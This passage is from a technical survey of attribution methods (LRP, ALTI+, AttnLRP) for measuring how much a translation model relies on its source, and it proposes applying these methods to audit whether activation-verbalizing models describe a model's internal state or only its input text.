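The small example layer below uses invented numbers. Inputs *a* and *b* come from the source, and *c* comes from the prefix. The outputs P and Q have relevance 0.6 and 0.4.

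| Input | Value | Weight to P | Adds to P | Relevance from P | Weight to Q | Adds to Q | Relevance from Q | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* (source) | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0.24 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| *b* (source) | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| *c* (prefix) | 3 | 1 | 3 | 0.36 | −1 | −3 | 0 | 0.36 |

P receives positive amounts of 2 from *a* and 3 from *c*, so *a* gets two fifths of P's 0.6 and *c* gets three fifths. Q receives 1 from *a* and 3 from *b*, so *a* gets a quarter of Q's 0.4 and *b* gets three quarters. In total, *a* gets 0.24 + 0.10 = 0.34, *b* gets 0.30 and *c* gets 0.36. The source share is the sum for *a* and *b*, 0.64, and the prefix share is the 0.36 from *c*.

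These shares depend on the rule. With α and β both at one half, *a* would fall to 0.17 and *b* would rise to 0.45. Voita and colleagues tried that setting and rejected it because the resulting contribution maps did not look reasonable. A share also doesn't predict what would happen without the input. Setting *c* to zero would lower P from 4 to 1 and raise Q from 1 to 4, but *c* gets no share for lowering Q.

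The rule suits layers that add up weighted inputs. It does not fit the softmax, the step in attention that turns scores into weights summing to 1, because every weight depends on all the scores at once. For this step the researchers used a first-order Taylor expansion, which approximates a function by its slope at the current inputs. With zero as the reference point, input *i* of a function *f* with *n* inputs adds

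zᵢ = f(0)/n + (slope of f with respect to xᵢ) · xᵢ

For example, attention scores of 1 and 0 give the first position a weight of 0.73. If both scores were zero, the weight would be 0.5, which is split equally so that each score starts with 0.25. Each score then adds its value multiplied by its slope. The first has a slope of 0.20, which brings it to 0.45, while the second is zero and stays at 0.25. These add up to 0.70 instead of 0.73 because the expansion is approximate. The alpha-beta rule converts them into proportions, 0.64 and 0.36, so the total relevance is conserved. Voita and colleagues treated layer normalization, which rescales vectors, and residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, in the same way.

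At each decoder layer, some relevance passes into the encoder and continues down to the source tokens. The rest continues to the prefix. Adding up the neurons of each token gives, for every step *t*,

Rₜ(source) + Rₜ(prefix) = 1

The first word of a translation has no prefix, so its source share is 1 by definition, even if the system begins every translation with the same word. Source share therefore does not measure how much the output depends on the source.

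### How the source share varies

Voita and colleagues trained English–French systems on 1 million to 30 million sentence pairs. They averaged the shares over 1,000 test pairs of equal length. The source share fell as the translation went on and dropped steeply at the end-of-sentence token. The researchers had expected a decline, since a longer prefix leaves less doubt about which source words to use and places more demands on fluency. A late token with a low source share may therefore be normal.

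Systems with more training data had higher source shares and drew on fewer source tokens for each word. During the training of a single system, the share first fell, then rose, and finally changed very little.

To imitate hallucination, the researchers replaced the prefix with the beginning of an unrelated French sentence. The source share dropped sharply at every later position, even when the false prefix was a single token. The share was higher when the system continued its own translations than when it continued human ones, perhaps because its own were simpler.

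They also tested exposure bias, a suspected cause of hallucination. In ordinary training, a system sees only correct prefixes, so it gets no practice recovering from its own mistakes. Minimum risk training avoids this by training the system on translations it has generated. Of the systems they compared, the one trained with this method had the highest source share under random prefixes. Replacing 10% of the target words with random ones during training also raised the source share, and doing the same to the source words lowered it. Making one input less reliable should make a system rely on it less, so these results are some evidence that the shares reflect how much the system relies on each input.

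The random-prefix result is weaker evidence about hallucination because the system did not write the prefix itself. The result shows how a system behaves when forced to continue unrelated text, and a system that hallucinates without being forced may behave differently.

### ALTI+

Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation*, introduced ALTI+, which computes shares from the vectors themselves instead of passing a score backward. Once a model has computed its attention weights, the rest of the attention step is multiplication and addition. Its output *y* is then a sum of transformed input vectors, plus a constant:

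y = T(x₁) + T(x₂) + … + T(xₙ) + constant

ALTI+ gives an input a larger share the closer its transformed vector is to the whole output:

share of j = max(0, ‖y‖₁ − ‖y − T(xⱼ)‖₁) / the same quantity added up over all inputs

The bars with a subscript 1 mean the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. Suppose the output is (5, 1), the source supplies (4, −1) and the prefix supplies (1, 2). The output's size is 6, and its distance is 3 from the source's vector and 5 from the prefix's. Subtracting each distance from the output's size gives 3 for the source and 1 for the prefix, so the source share for this layer is 3/(3 + 1) = 0.75. An input gets no share if its vector's distance from the output is greater than the output's size.

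To combine layers, ALTI+ multiplies the shares along each path from an input to the final vector and adds the products. If a decoder layer takes 30% directly from the source and 70% from the layer below, whose vectors are 40% source, the source share after that layer is 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.40 = 0.58.

Unlike LRP, ALTI+ omits the decoder's feed-forward blocks, which transform each vector separately after attention, and stops before the model scores the vocabulary. LRP can therefore measure contributions to a particular word's score, whereas ALTI+ measures contributions to the vector used to predict the word.

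This narrower goal means ALTI+ needs less computation than LRP. LRP runs a separate backward pass through all the neurons from the logit of every generated token. ALTI+ takes its quantities from the forward pass, compares whole vectors, and obtains the shares for every output token by multiplying one table per layer. Xu and colleagues, who used LRP to study hallucinations from damaged sources, had to reduce the computation when they built a detector. They cut source sentences to 40 tokens and followed influence back through only the ten most recent output tokens.

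Both methods try to improve on reading attention weights directly. A large weight has little effect if the vector it multiplies is close to zero, as the vector for the source's end-of-sentence token often is. Ferrando and colleagues found that the more attention this token receives, the more of the decoder's information comes from the prefix, so attending to it may be a way of skipping the source. They also checked single-layer shares against human judgments of which source word corresponds to which translated word. The shares had an error rate of 38.8%, compared with 47.7% for attention weights.

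They then provoked hallucinations by inserting a token for an unknown word into the prefix, and ALTI+ assigned the source a much smaller share in these translations. The share was also very low in translations from English into Zulu and Xhosa, which had little training data. Consistent with this, Guerreiro and colleagues later found that detached hallucinations were more common in such languages, but they inferred the weaker reliance on the source from the hallucinations rather than measuring it.

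### Source share and natural hallucinations

*Detecting and Mitigating Hallucinations in Machine Translation* (Dale, Voita and colleagues, 2023) used ALTI+ to test source share on hallucinations that arise without interference, which neither of these studies had done. It used translations that professional translators had labeled for *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack*.

The translations in that test set come from a German–English Transformer trained on two thirds of a corpus of 5.8 million sentence pairs. The researchers removed noisy pairs from the remaining third, which left about 1.3 million sentences for the system to translate. To find enough hallucinations, they chose candidates with ten existing detection methods. For each method they generally took the 250 worst-scoring translations and sampled 250 more from roughly the worst 0.4%. About 60% of the 3,415 labeled translations were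 correct. Dale and colleagues count 323 hallucinations in the released data, while the original paper reports 294.

The labels separate three kinds of hallucination. Oscillatory hallucinations repeat words or phrases by mistake. Strongly detached ones keep some connection to the source, as when a sentence about expensive bus tickets in Stockholm became one about a hotel in central Stockholm. Fully detached ones have no connection to the source, as when a sentence about opening the windows and enjoying the view became "The staff were very friendly and helpful."

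For each translation, Dale and colleagues averaged the source share over the output tokens and treated a low average as a sign of hallucination. They compared this method with sequence log-probability (the average log-probability the system gave its own tokens), which had been the best detector until then. They also tried LaBSE, a separate model that compares the meanings of sentences in different languages.

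| Detector | AUC, all hallucinations | Precision, all | AUC, fully detached | Precision, fully detached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALTI+ source share | 84.9 | 12.5 | 98.7 | 67.4 |
| Sequence log-probability | 83.0 | 13.9 | 93.5 | 31.0 |
| LaBSE | 91.7 | 25.9 | 98.5 | 70.3 |

AUC is the percentage of the time that a randomly chosen hallucination gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen non-hallucinated translation. Guessing gives 50. Precision is the percentage of flagged translations that are hallucinations, with the threshold set to catch 90% of hallucinations.

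ALTI+ detects fully detached hallucinations much better than log-probability does. Catching 106 of the 118 counted in the original paper would produce about 50 false alarms with ALTI+ and about 235 with log-probability. ALTI+ also roughly matches LaBSE without a second model.

The advantage almost disappears when all hallucinations are counted. To catch 90% of the 323 hallucinations, ALTI+ would have to flag about 2,300 of the 3,415 translations. Its precision would then be 12.5%, barely above the 9.5% from flagging every translation.

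Averaging over tokens explains much of this difference. Suppose a token that draws on the source has a hypothetical source share of 0.6 and a detached token has 0.3. A fully detached translation of 20 tokens averages 0.30, which stands out. If only five tokens are detached, the average is 0.525, which is easy to mistake for a correct translation with a slightly low share. Dale and colleagues found that strongly detached hallucinations fell into two groups, one scoring like full hallucinations and the other like ordinary errors. They suggest looking for partial hallucinations token by token. Other researchers have used gradient and perturbation methods to find word-level errors, according to *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation* (2026).

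A high source share is not a sign of quality either. In a second experiment, Dale and colleagues generated several alternatives for each suspect translation and kept the one with the highest share. Human annotators found at least 2.5 times fewer hallucinations afterward, about the same reduction as with COMET-QE, a model trained to estimate translation quality. But the translations chosen by source share contained more errors of other kinds.

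The comparison is also affected by how the researchers chose the test set. They used ten selection methods, including log-probability but not ALTI+. The set therefore contains many correct translations that were selected because their log-probability was low, and these count as false alarms for log-probability. It also lacks any hallucination that all ten methods missed. The fully detached cases include repeats, with only 44 distinct translations among them.

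A broader test did not reproduce the advantage. In *HalOmi*, Dale, Voita and colleagues (2023) had translators label output from Meta's multilingual system NLLB-200 in 18 translation directions. They chose some translations at random and others using several detectors, this time including both ALTI+ and log-probability. Log-probability was more reliable than ALTI+ on average, perhaps partly because the selection was fairer to it, but the languages and the system had also changed. They concluded that findings from a single language pair mostly failed to hold across the 18 directions. In the same test, a variant of ALTI+ was the best detector of omissions. It measures how much each source token contributed to the translation, so it can reveal parts of the source that the system left out.

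### Hallucinations that draw on the source

Xu and colleagues tested whether hallucinations have a low source share, using pairs of English–Chinese translations in which a small change to the source had turned a good translation into a hallucination. They computed shares with the same version of LRP as Voita and colleagues. The hallucinations had a higher source share than the good translations, by about 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. The system also did not rely more on the end-of-sentence token when it hallucinated, since that token supplied 10.8% of the source's contribution in hallucinations and 11.2% in good translations.

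The researchers found two better signs in how contributions are distributed within the source. The first is how concentrated the contributions are. They rescaled the contributions so that the average source token had a value of 1, then counted the fraction of tokens above a threshold. This fraction was smaller for hallucinations, by about one standard deviation for both repetitive and fluent ones. In hallucinations, the tokens above the threshold were mostly at the beginning of the source, even when the damage was elsewhere.

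The second sign is staticity, meaning that the source contributions hardly change from one output token to the next, whereas a good translation moves through the source. Xu and colleagues measured staticity by dividing the output into short windows, averaging the source contributions within each, and computing the cosine similarity between neighboring windows. They tried windows of one, two and three tokens and kept the highest similarity. Longer windows can detect loops, because if a system alternates between two source tokens, neighboring one-token windows have no similarity but neighboring two-token windows are identical. Staticity was 3.2 standard deviations higher in repetitive hallucinations and 2.2 higher in fluent ones.

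These signs also helped detect hallucinations that had not been deliberately induced. The researchers trained a classifier with fewer than 400 parameters on about 1,000 artificial examples and tested it on human-labeled translations of talks and European legislation.

| Detector | AUC, English–Chinese | AUC, German–English |
|---|---|---|
| All LRP features | 96.5 | 91.4 |
| Without staticity | 80.0 | 76.6 |
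| Without the contributions of the first and last source tokens | 96.1 | 92.7 |
| Same features from attention weights | 68.6 | 70.1 |
| System's own probability | 49.8 | 37.7 |

Most of the detection performance came from staticity, and the total source share was not among the features. The system's own probability did no better than guessing, although it had been the strongest earlier detector on the German–English test set. In this test, the texts differed from the training data, and the researchers noticed that the system gave low probability to faithful translations with rare words and high probability to hallucinations made of common words.

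About a quarter to a half of these test translations were hallucinations, far more than in normal use. In 10,000 ordinary news sentences, 45% of the classifier's 20 most confident detections were correct. Requiring agreement with LASER, another model that compares sentences across languages, raised the share that were correct to 89%, but the two together found only about nine hallucinations.

*Layer-Resolved Optimal Transport for Hallucination Detection in NMT and Abstractive Summarization* (Onyshchuk, Tarnavskyi and Sumyk, 2026) reports both signs in the test set that Dale and colleagues used for ALTI+. It measures how far the decoder's attention would have to move to cover the source evenly. This distance averaged 0.296 for hallucinations and 0.249 for correct translations, so attention was more concentrated in the hallucinations. Attention also moved less between steps in hallucinations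 (0.082) than in correct translations (0.124). A detector based on how often the most-attended source token changes had an AUC of 95.7 for fully detached hallucinations, 67.2 for strongly detached ones, and 50.8 for repetitive ones, which is no better than chance.

This supports the two signs only indirectly, because attention weights can differ from contributions. In the fluent hallucinations that Xu and colleagues studied, attention was less static than in good translations, while LRP contributions were more static. An earlier attention-based detector performed close to chance across the 18 translation directions in *HalOmi*.

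Onyshchuk and colleagues also applied their measure of concentration to summaries of news articles. It identified unfaithful summaries with a balanced accuracy of about 57%, compared with 50% for guessing and 70% to 74% for a model trained for the task. They attribute the low accuracy to a different kind of error, in which the system attends to the right passage but misrepresents it. A method that tracks where information comes from cannot detect such errors.

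### Why the studies disagree

The studies differ in how they obtained their hallucinations and in how they measured the source share.

| Study | Origin of the hallucinations | Method | Source share in hallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voita and colleagues | Imitated with an unrelated prefix | LRP | Much lower |
| Ferrando and colleagues | Stray token in the prefix | ALTI+ | Much lower |
| Dale and colleagues | Ordinary sentences | ALTI+ | Lower, mainly if fully detached |
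| Xu and colleagues | Damaged source | LRP | About 0.1 higher |

The choice of method can't be the whole explanation, because LRP produced both the sharpest drop and the only rise. The origin of the hallucinations fits the results better, since interfering with the prefix lowered the source share and interfering with the source raised it. An unusual input may receive a larger share of the prediction regardless of what the system does with it. If so, the source share in artificial hallucinations partly reflects the interference, and Dale and colleagues' natural hallucinations are the best evidence on whether source share falls when a system hallucinates.

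Xu and colleagues conclude that the low-share hypothesis does not hold for hallucinations that a system generates itself. That seems too broad, because they compared source shares only on damaged sentences and don't report them for their natural hallucinations. They also looked only at the first 15 output tokens. The prefix gains influence as it grows, so they might have missed a later drop in the source share.

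The natural hallucinations in the German–English set may also be unusually dependent on the prefix. Most of the fully detached ones contain long stretches that appear often in the training data, according to *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack*, though only 4 of the 44 distinct translations copy a training sentence exactly. Once a system has written the beginning of a stock phrase about friendly hotel staff, it can complete the phrase from the prefix alone. A hallucination that stays fixed on two or three source words could be just as wrong and still have a high source share.

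Total share and staticity are therefore compatible signs. Total share measures how much of the prediction comes from the source, and staticity indicates whether the system is moving through the source's content. Computing both on the same natural hallucinations, with LRP and with ALTI+, would show how much of the disagreement comes from the method and how much from the data.

### Translation by large language models

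Large language models complicate the measurement because they usually have no separate encoder. The source sentence is in a prompt, often after several sample translations, so the measurement has to separate the source's share of each prediction from the shares of the prefix and any sample translations.

Zaranis, Guerreiro and Martins (2024), in *Analyzing Context Contributions in LLM-based Machine Translation*, applied ALTI, the method that ALTI+ extends, to models with 7 billion parameters, using prompts with five sample translations. The source share again declined toward the end of the output while the prefix share grew. Samples near the start of the prompt generally contributed more than later ones, but a task description placed before them contributed very little, so position alone doesn't explain the pattern.

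They then checked whether a low source share identified fully detached hallucinations, which another language model had labeled.

| Model and direction | Hallucinations | AUC of low source share |
|---|---|---|
| Tower, German–English | 11 of 1,021 | 97.3 |
| Tower, English–Russian | 10 of 1,107 | 88.7 |
| LLaMA-2, English–Russian | 23 of 1,107 | 52.3 |

Tower is a version of LLaMA-2 that received further training for translation. Its hallucinations were usually exact copies of a sample translation in the prompt. In one case, the source contributed only about a quarter as much as the German side of the sample that Tower copied. LLaMA-2's hallucinations were not usually copies, and the source share was useless there. With so few cases, the exact figures are uncertain, but the difference between copying and other failures makes sense. Attribution can trace copied words to the passage in the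 prompt they came from. But because the shares must add up to 1, it also credits the input for words that came from what the model learned in training.

Even the method that needed less compute was demanding at this scale, so Zaranis and colleagues had to exclude every case in which the prompt and translation together exceeded 400 tokens, and they did not test larger models.

The errors have also changed. *Fabricator or dynamic translator?* (2026) cites earlier findings that hallucinations from large language models consist mostly of translations into the wrong language, extra text and failed attempts to translate. The extra text may be only partly detached from the source, which makes it harder to detect. A source share averaged over the whole translation is least reliable in these cases.

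## Applying source-share attribution to a verbalizer

Most verbalizers are decoder-only language models, so measuring their source share is much like measuring it in a large language model that translates from a prompt. For each word of an explanation, an attribution method gives

share of activation + share of prompt + share of prefix = 1

The prompt's share covers the fixed instructions and any question. In translation systems with a separate encoder, the source's share for the first word is always 100%. A verbalizer's first word can come from the activation or the prompt, so the activation's share is worth measuring there. No words have been generated yet, so any influence from the activation is direct. For a yes/no question, the first word is the whole answer.

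How far down the auditor should trace depends on where the activation enters the model. In an NLA, the activation replaces an embedding, so the auditor can trace to the bottom of the model. An Activation Oracle adds its activation at layer 1, and tracing below that point could lose the activation's credit or give it to the question mark that serves as its placeholder. The auditor should stop there and split the slot's credit between the activation and the placeholder's own vector.

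Xu and colleagues' two signs of hallucination, concentration and staticity, describe how contributions are spread over the source tokens. They are meaningless for a single vector because its rescaled contribution is always 1. The cosine similarity between neighboring windows is also always 1, so every explanation would look completely static. Both signs become usable when a verbalizer receives activations from many positions, as LatentQA and Activation Oracles can. If an adapter expands one activation into 64 soft tokens, the auditor can compute both signs, but the soft tokens don't follow the order of the source text, so there is no reason to expect the contributions to move through them during a good explanation.

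### Methods for decoder-only models

Three methods illustrate the main options. To use any of them, an auditor needs the verbalizer's weights and internal vectors, and has to rerun the method for each word they want to explain.

| Method | What the scores add up to | Computation per explained word |
|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | The word's logit, less what bias terms absorb | One forward and one backward pass |
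| ALTI-Logit | The word's logit, with a separate entry for each feed-forward block | Two forward passes |
| Integrated gradients | The change in the word's logit from a baseline input | One forward and one backward pass for each step from the baseline |

Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, extended layerwise relevance propagation to attention. Where attention multiplies a weight by a value, each factor gets half the relevance. For the softmax, the relevance of input *i* is

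Rᵢ(in) = xᵢ · [ Rᵢ(out) − sᵢ · total R(out) ]

where xᵢ is the attention score and sᵢ is the resulting weight. For example, scores of 1 and 0 give weights of 0.73 and 0.27. If relevance of 0.6 and 0.4 arrives from above, the first score receives 0.6 − 0.73 = −0.13 and the second receives nothing. The remaining 1.13 goes to a bias term, because a softmax produces equal weights even when every score is zero. Achtibat and colleagues count this relevance as conserved, but it never reaches a token.

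Contributions can also be negative, which was not possible in the version Voita and colleagues used. If the activation contributes 3 logits, the prompt −2 and the prefix 1, the total is 2 logits and the activation's share is 150%. An auditor should therefore report contributions in logits as well as shares.

Achtibat and colleagues also criticize the version that Voita and colleagues used, because it can be numerically unstable and does not conserve relevance when attention multiplies matrices. To compare methods, they removed tokens from Wikipedia text in order of relevance and measured how much faster LLaMA-2-7B's confidence fell when the most relevant tokens were removed first. AttnLRP scored 10.93, an earlier version of relevance propagation 7.85, integrated gradients 4.05 and random scores −0.07.

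The researchers' software library, LXT, works on LLaMA and other models. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) describes a version of LRP that follows the computation graph standard software records for training. It doesn't need separate code for each architecture, which could help with verbalizers that have unusual adapters. *Revisiting LRP* notes that earlier versions of LRP ignore how a Transformer encodes position and so lose some relevance. This matters for a verbalizer because its slot is always in the same position, and it may have learned to attend to that position regardless of the vector there.

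*Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues, 2023) introduced ALTI-Logit, which calculates how much each input token contributes to a word's logit. The method relies on a model's last vector being the sum of everything the layers have added at that position, which makes the word's logit a sum too. Suppose two middle-layer vectors contribute 10 and 4 logits to a word, and one input token supplies half of the first vector and a quarter of the second. That token contributes 10 × ½ + 4 × ¼ = 6 logits.

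ALTI-Logit does not trace the output of the feed-forward blocks back to the input. Researchers have found factual knowledge stored in these blocks, but the blocks also process information that came from the activation. Their contribution therefore can't be attributed to the verbalizer's prior alone.

Integrated gradients moves the input in small steps from a baseline to its real value and adds up the gradients along the way. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) uses a baseline of padding tokens and notes that the size of the scores depends on the scale of the embeddings. The vector in an open-model NLA's slot is much longer than an ordinary embedding, so its length alone might give it a large score.

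The best attribution method seems to depend on the model. In *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) tested whether each method could find the subject that determines a verb's singular or plural form. On Llama-3.2-1B, one of the two highest-scoring tokens belonged to the subject in 88% of sentences with AttnLRP and 69% with ALTI-Logit. On the small version of GPT-2, it did in 71% with AttnLRP and 87% with ALTI-Logit. The researchers could not explain the reversal.

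### Evidence from models that take images or sound

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied gradient attribution to their target model to check an NLA's account of why that model had ignored a tool's wrong answer, but they report no source shares for the NLA itself. The case for using source shares on verbalizers comes from work on translation and on models that take images or sound, so this use is a proposal rather than an established test.

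The closest precedent is *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (Allouche and Keshet, 2026). It studied language models that receive an image or a recording as a series of vectors in the format of token embeddings, much as a verbalizer receives soft tokens. Allouche and Keshet used AttnLRP on 100 questions about whether an object was in a picture and 100 about whether a sound was in a recording. The correct answer was always yes. The image vectors received 0.10 of the relevance in LLaVA-1.5-7B, and the audio vectors received 0.34 in Qwen2-Audio-7B. LLaVA still answered 66 of its 100 questions correctly, so a share of 0.10 doesn't mean that a model is ignoring its input, and an auditor can't apply one model's threshold to another.

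Allouche and Keshet then adjusted the models' internal vectors during generation to move relevance toward the image. Of LLaVA's 34 wrong answers, 23 became correct. The image's share rose by an average of 0.121 in those cases and 0.031 in the 11 that stayed wrong. In a larger test, also on pictures that contained the object, increasing the image's relevance raised accuracy from 83.2% to 90.4%. Applying the same procedure to random tokens had almost no effect (83.4%), and reducing the image's relevance lowered accuracy slightly (82.7%).

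This is evidence that the share reflects something the answer depends on. But the errors in these tests were failures to report an object that was present, and a confabulating verbalizer makes the opposite error. The caption results are closer to an auditor's problem. The adjustment reduced the proportion of LLaVA's sentences that mentioned a nonexistent object from 52% to 42.7%, although the captions also included slightly fewer of the real objects.

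The location of the relevance also mattered. Reducing relevance only in the part of the picture that showed the object lowered accuracy by 3.4 points, compared with 0.6 for reducing it across the whole picture. When LLaVA was wrong, relevance tended to be spread thinly over the image. When Voita and colleagues forced a translation system to continue an unrelated prefix, its source contributions also became widely spread and stayed that way. In the hallucinations that Xu and colleagues studied, however, source contributions were unusually concentrated. Neither a narrow nor a wide spread is therefore a reliable warning, so an auditor who injects many positions should check whether the relevance falls on the right ones.

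### Credit for an occupied slot

The activation share can be large simply because the slot contains an activation. Training teaches a verbalizer to use the slot for nearly every explanation, and all activations have a large part in common. The method might therefore attribute a word mostly to the slot even if the verbalizer would have written that word for any activation. Similarly, Arras and colleagues found that in ordinary text, ALTI-Logit gives high relevance to the beginning-of-text token, even though that token is identical in every text.

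Suppose an NLA is explaining the activation at the line break after "grab it" and has written "a rhyme about a". The next word could be "rabbit" or "mouse". To test whether the share depends on the couplet, the auditor keeps the prompt and prefix but replaces the activation with one from a court ruling. The numbers below are invented. They are in logits and leave out anything the bias terms absorb.

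| Activation in the slot | Word | From activation | From prompt | From prefix | Logit | Activation share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Couplet | rabbit | 6.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 10.0 | 60% |
| Couplet | mouse | 4.5 | 1.0 | 2.5 | 8.0 | 56% |
| Court ruling | rabbit | 5.7 | 1.0 | 2.8 | 9.5 | 60% |
| Court ruling | mouse | 5.6 | 1.0 | 2.4 | 9.0 | 62% |

The activation's share of "rabbit" is 60% in both runs. This share alone doesn't show whether the NLA has read the couplet.

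The auditor can learn more by attributing the difference between the two words. Yin and Neubig (2022) developed this approach for language models in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*. When GPT-2 completes "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking", ordinary attribution mostly credits "from", which requires a verb ending in "-ing". Attributing the choice of "barking" over "crying" points to "dog", and attributing the choice of "barking" over "walking" points to "stop". Across a range of grammatical tests, contrastive scores usually matched the known evidence better than ordinary ones, especially when the evidence was far from the predicted word.

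The method fits log-probabilities well because the term that normalizes the probabilities is the same for both words and cancels:

log p(rabbit) − log p(mouse) = logit(rabbit) − logit(mouse)

Subtracting the "mouse" rows from the "rabbit" rows gives

| Activation in the slot | From activation | From prompt | From prefix | Total difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Couplet | 1.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Court ruling | 0.1 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

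With the couplet's activation, "rabbit" is 7.4 times as probable as "mouse", and the activation supplies 1.5 nats of the 2.0-nat difference. With the court ruling's activation, "rabbit" is only 1.6 times as probable, and the activation supplies 0.1 nats. Most of the 6.0 logits that the slot contributed to "rabbit" were therefore unrelated to rabbits. The prefix's contribution also changes slightly, although its words are the same, because the activation affects how the NLA processes them.

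The activation's measured contribution depends on which alternative word the auditor chooses. If the auditor compared "rabbit" with "bunny", the contribution might be close to zero even if the activation had determined the animal. A good alternative is a word the verbalizer writes when it receives the swapped activation. For an Activation Oracle that tends to answer "No" by default, the natural comparison is "Yes" against "No".

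### Forcing another explanation's opening

Voita and colleagues' random-prefix experiment also suggests a test that doesn't require attribution. The auditor puts the couplet's activation in the slot, supplies the opening words of an explanation of the court ruling as if the verbalizer had written them, and lets it continue. The continuation may return to the couplet or go on about the court case. Any new details about the case are invented, since the ruling's activation is not in the slot.

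An NLA's explanation has four or five snippets, so the auditor should try openings that stop partway through a snippet as well as at the end of one. These invented results show the average number of claims in the continuation.

| Forced opening | NLA X: couplet / court case | NLA Y: couplet / court case |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5 / 0.0 | 3.6 / 0.0 |
| One word | 3.4 / 0.1 | 2.0 / 1.5 |
| Half a snippet | 2.6 / 0.8 | 0.3 / 3.1 |
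| A whole snippet | 3.0 / 0.2 | 0.2 / 3.3 |

NLA X finishes the sentence it was given and then goes back to describing its activation. NLA Y keeps building on the opening, so one early mistake could lead to a whole explanation of consistent but false claims.

Two controls help interpret the results. Running the verbalizer on the ruling's activation with the ruling's own opening gives the normal number of claims about the case. Running it on a third, unrelated activation with the same opening shows how much of the continuation comes from the opening alone. If the unrelated activation and the couplet's activation produce the same continuations, the verbalizer has effectively stopped using the activation in the slot.

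Contrastive attribution can show why a verbalizer fails to return. Suppose the next word could be "rhyme" or "judge". If the activation contributes 1.2 nats toward "rhyme" and the prefix contributes 4.0 toward "judge", the verbalizer is still using the activation but the prefix outweighs it. If the activation contributes nothing to the difference, the verbalizer isn't using it for this choice.

As with random prefixes in translation, failures in this test don't show how often a verbalizer goes wrong by itself. A more realistic version starts from a mistake the verbalizer made. The auditor samples several explanations of one activation, finds one with an early false detail, and repeatedly has the verbalizer continue from just after that detail. The auditor then counts how many continuations build on the mistake and compares them with continuations from a corrected opening.

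A finished NLA might recover from a random prefix better than the same NLA after supervised training alone, because the last stage of NLA training uses the verbalizer's own explanations. Minimum risk training, which similarly uses a translation model's own outputs, raised source shares under random prefixes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released their training code and several trained NLAs, so other researchers could test this.

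### What attribution adds to swapping

With a single activation, attribution adds little to a swap test. In the rabbit example, the preference for "rabbit" fell from 2.0 to 0.5 nats. The auditor could have measured this drop from the token probabilities, and the activation must account for all 1.5 nats because nothing else changed. Its attribution score was 1.4. Integrated gradients with the court ruling's activation as the baseline would give exactly 1.5, because its scores add up to the change in the logits and only one input differs, but it would take many more passes than the swap test.

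Attribution is more useful when a verbalizer reads many positions. Swapping fifty positions one at a time takes fifty runs, and if two positions carry the same fact, swapping either one alone changes nothing, so both look unimportant. AttnLRP scores all fifty in one backward pass. Integrated gradients from a swapped set of activations divides the total change among the positions, although its intermediate steps are mixtures of the swapped and original activations that the target model may never produce. The auditor can then swap the highest-scoring positions together to confirm that they matter.

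Attribution can also show which words in the prompt or prefix influenced an answer. Suppose a verbalizer is asked whether the target model represents the user as a Russian speaker, and it answers yes. A large contribution from "Russian" in the question suggests the verbalizer is only repeating the question. Rewording the question tests this more directly, but attribution shows which word to change. Within an explanation, attribution can trace "Japan" to "Tokyo" in the prefix, which helps the auditor group claims that depend on one another.

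It may even be possible to look inside a single activation, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues count as something an NLA does not allow. Arras and colleagues show that AttnLRP's scores equal the input multiplied by a modified gradient *g*. The slot's score is then the sum *g* · *h* over all the numbers in the activation, and it splits along with the activation. Writing *h* as the corpus mean *m* plus the part *d* specific to this text gives

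g · h = g · m + g · d

A large first term would be a sign of the occupied-slot problem, and the auditor could detect it without a second run. A sparse autoencoder could divide *d* further into concept directions, with a separate score for whatever its dictionary fails to capture. A high score for a "rabbit" direction would be more informative than a high score for the whole slot. But the gradient depends on the activation, so these scores only approximate the effect of removing a direction. The auditor should check them by actually removing it.

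## Separating the model's internal state from the text it has read

A verbalizer can pass every test described so far by text inversion, which means recovering the source text from the activation and answering as any reader of that text would. Its explanations will then change when the activation changes, carry plenty of information about the activation, and lose detail gradually as the activation degrades. But an auditor who has the transcript could get the same answers by giving it to an ordinary language model.

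A verbalizer can do this without recovering the whole text, because a few phrases may be enough to answer a question. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that NLA explanations sometimes quote sentences from the source text word for word. Their NLA can't copy everything, because its explanations have fewer than 500 tokens and its training texts were longer.

### What "beyond the text" can mean

The text and the target model's weights together determine an activation. For a fixed model, the text therefore determines everything in the activation, even a plan that the model hasn't written down.

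An auditor can still test whether an explanation adds anything for a particular reader. The auditor gives the reader the text alone, then the text with the explanation, and measures how much the explanation raises the probability the reader assigns to the right answer. Translation researchers used the same measure, called conditional cross-mutual information, with neighboring sentences instead of an explanation. The result depends on the reader as well as the verbalizer.

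Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, made a similar comparison using facts that a text implies but doesn't state. They asked Qwen3-8B for the age group of a blog's author, the period of a book, or the native language of someone writing an essay in English. They gave Qwen either the text or an NLA's explanations of four to eight activations from random positions in it. Qwen was more accurate with the explanations in almost all of the 32 wordings they tried for each question. But given only the text, Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model, did much better than Qwen, which left less for an NLA to add. An explanation can therefore contain facts that a weaker reader fails to infer from the text but a stronger one would, so an auditor should compare a verbalizer with the strongest reader available.

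Bazzani and Mossing call these facts latent knowledge of the target model. But their NLA is itself a trained copy of Qwen3-8B, and it may have recovered some of the text and inferred something from it that ordinary Qwen doesn't infer when asked. The result shows that Qwen got information from the explanations that it failed to get from the text, but not that the target model had already inferred the author's age.

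Researchers can also change the target model's internal state while keeping the visible text the same, either by fine-tuning the model or by steering it with an added vector. A verbalizer that only recovers the text would give the same explanations before and after the change. A weaker version of this test changes the earlier text and keeps only the words near the activation the same.

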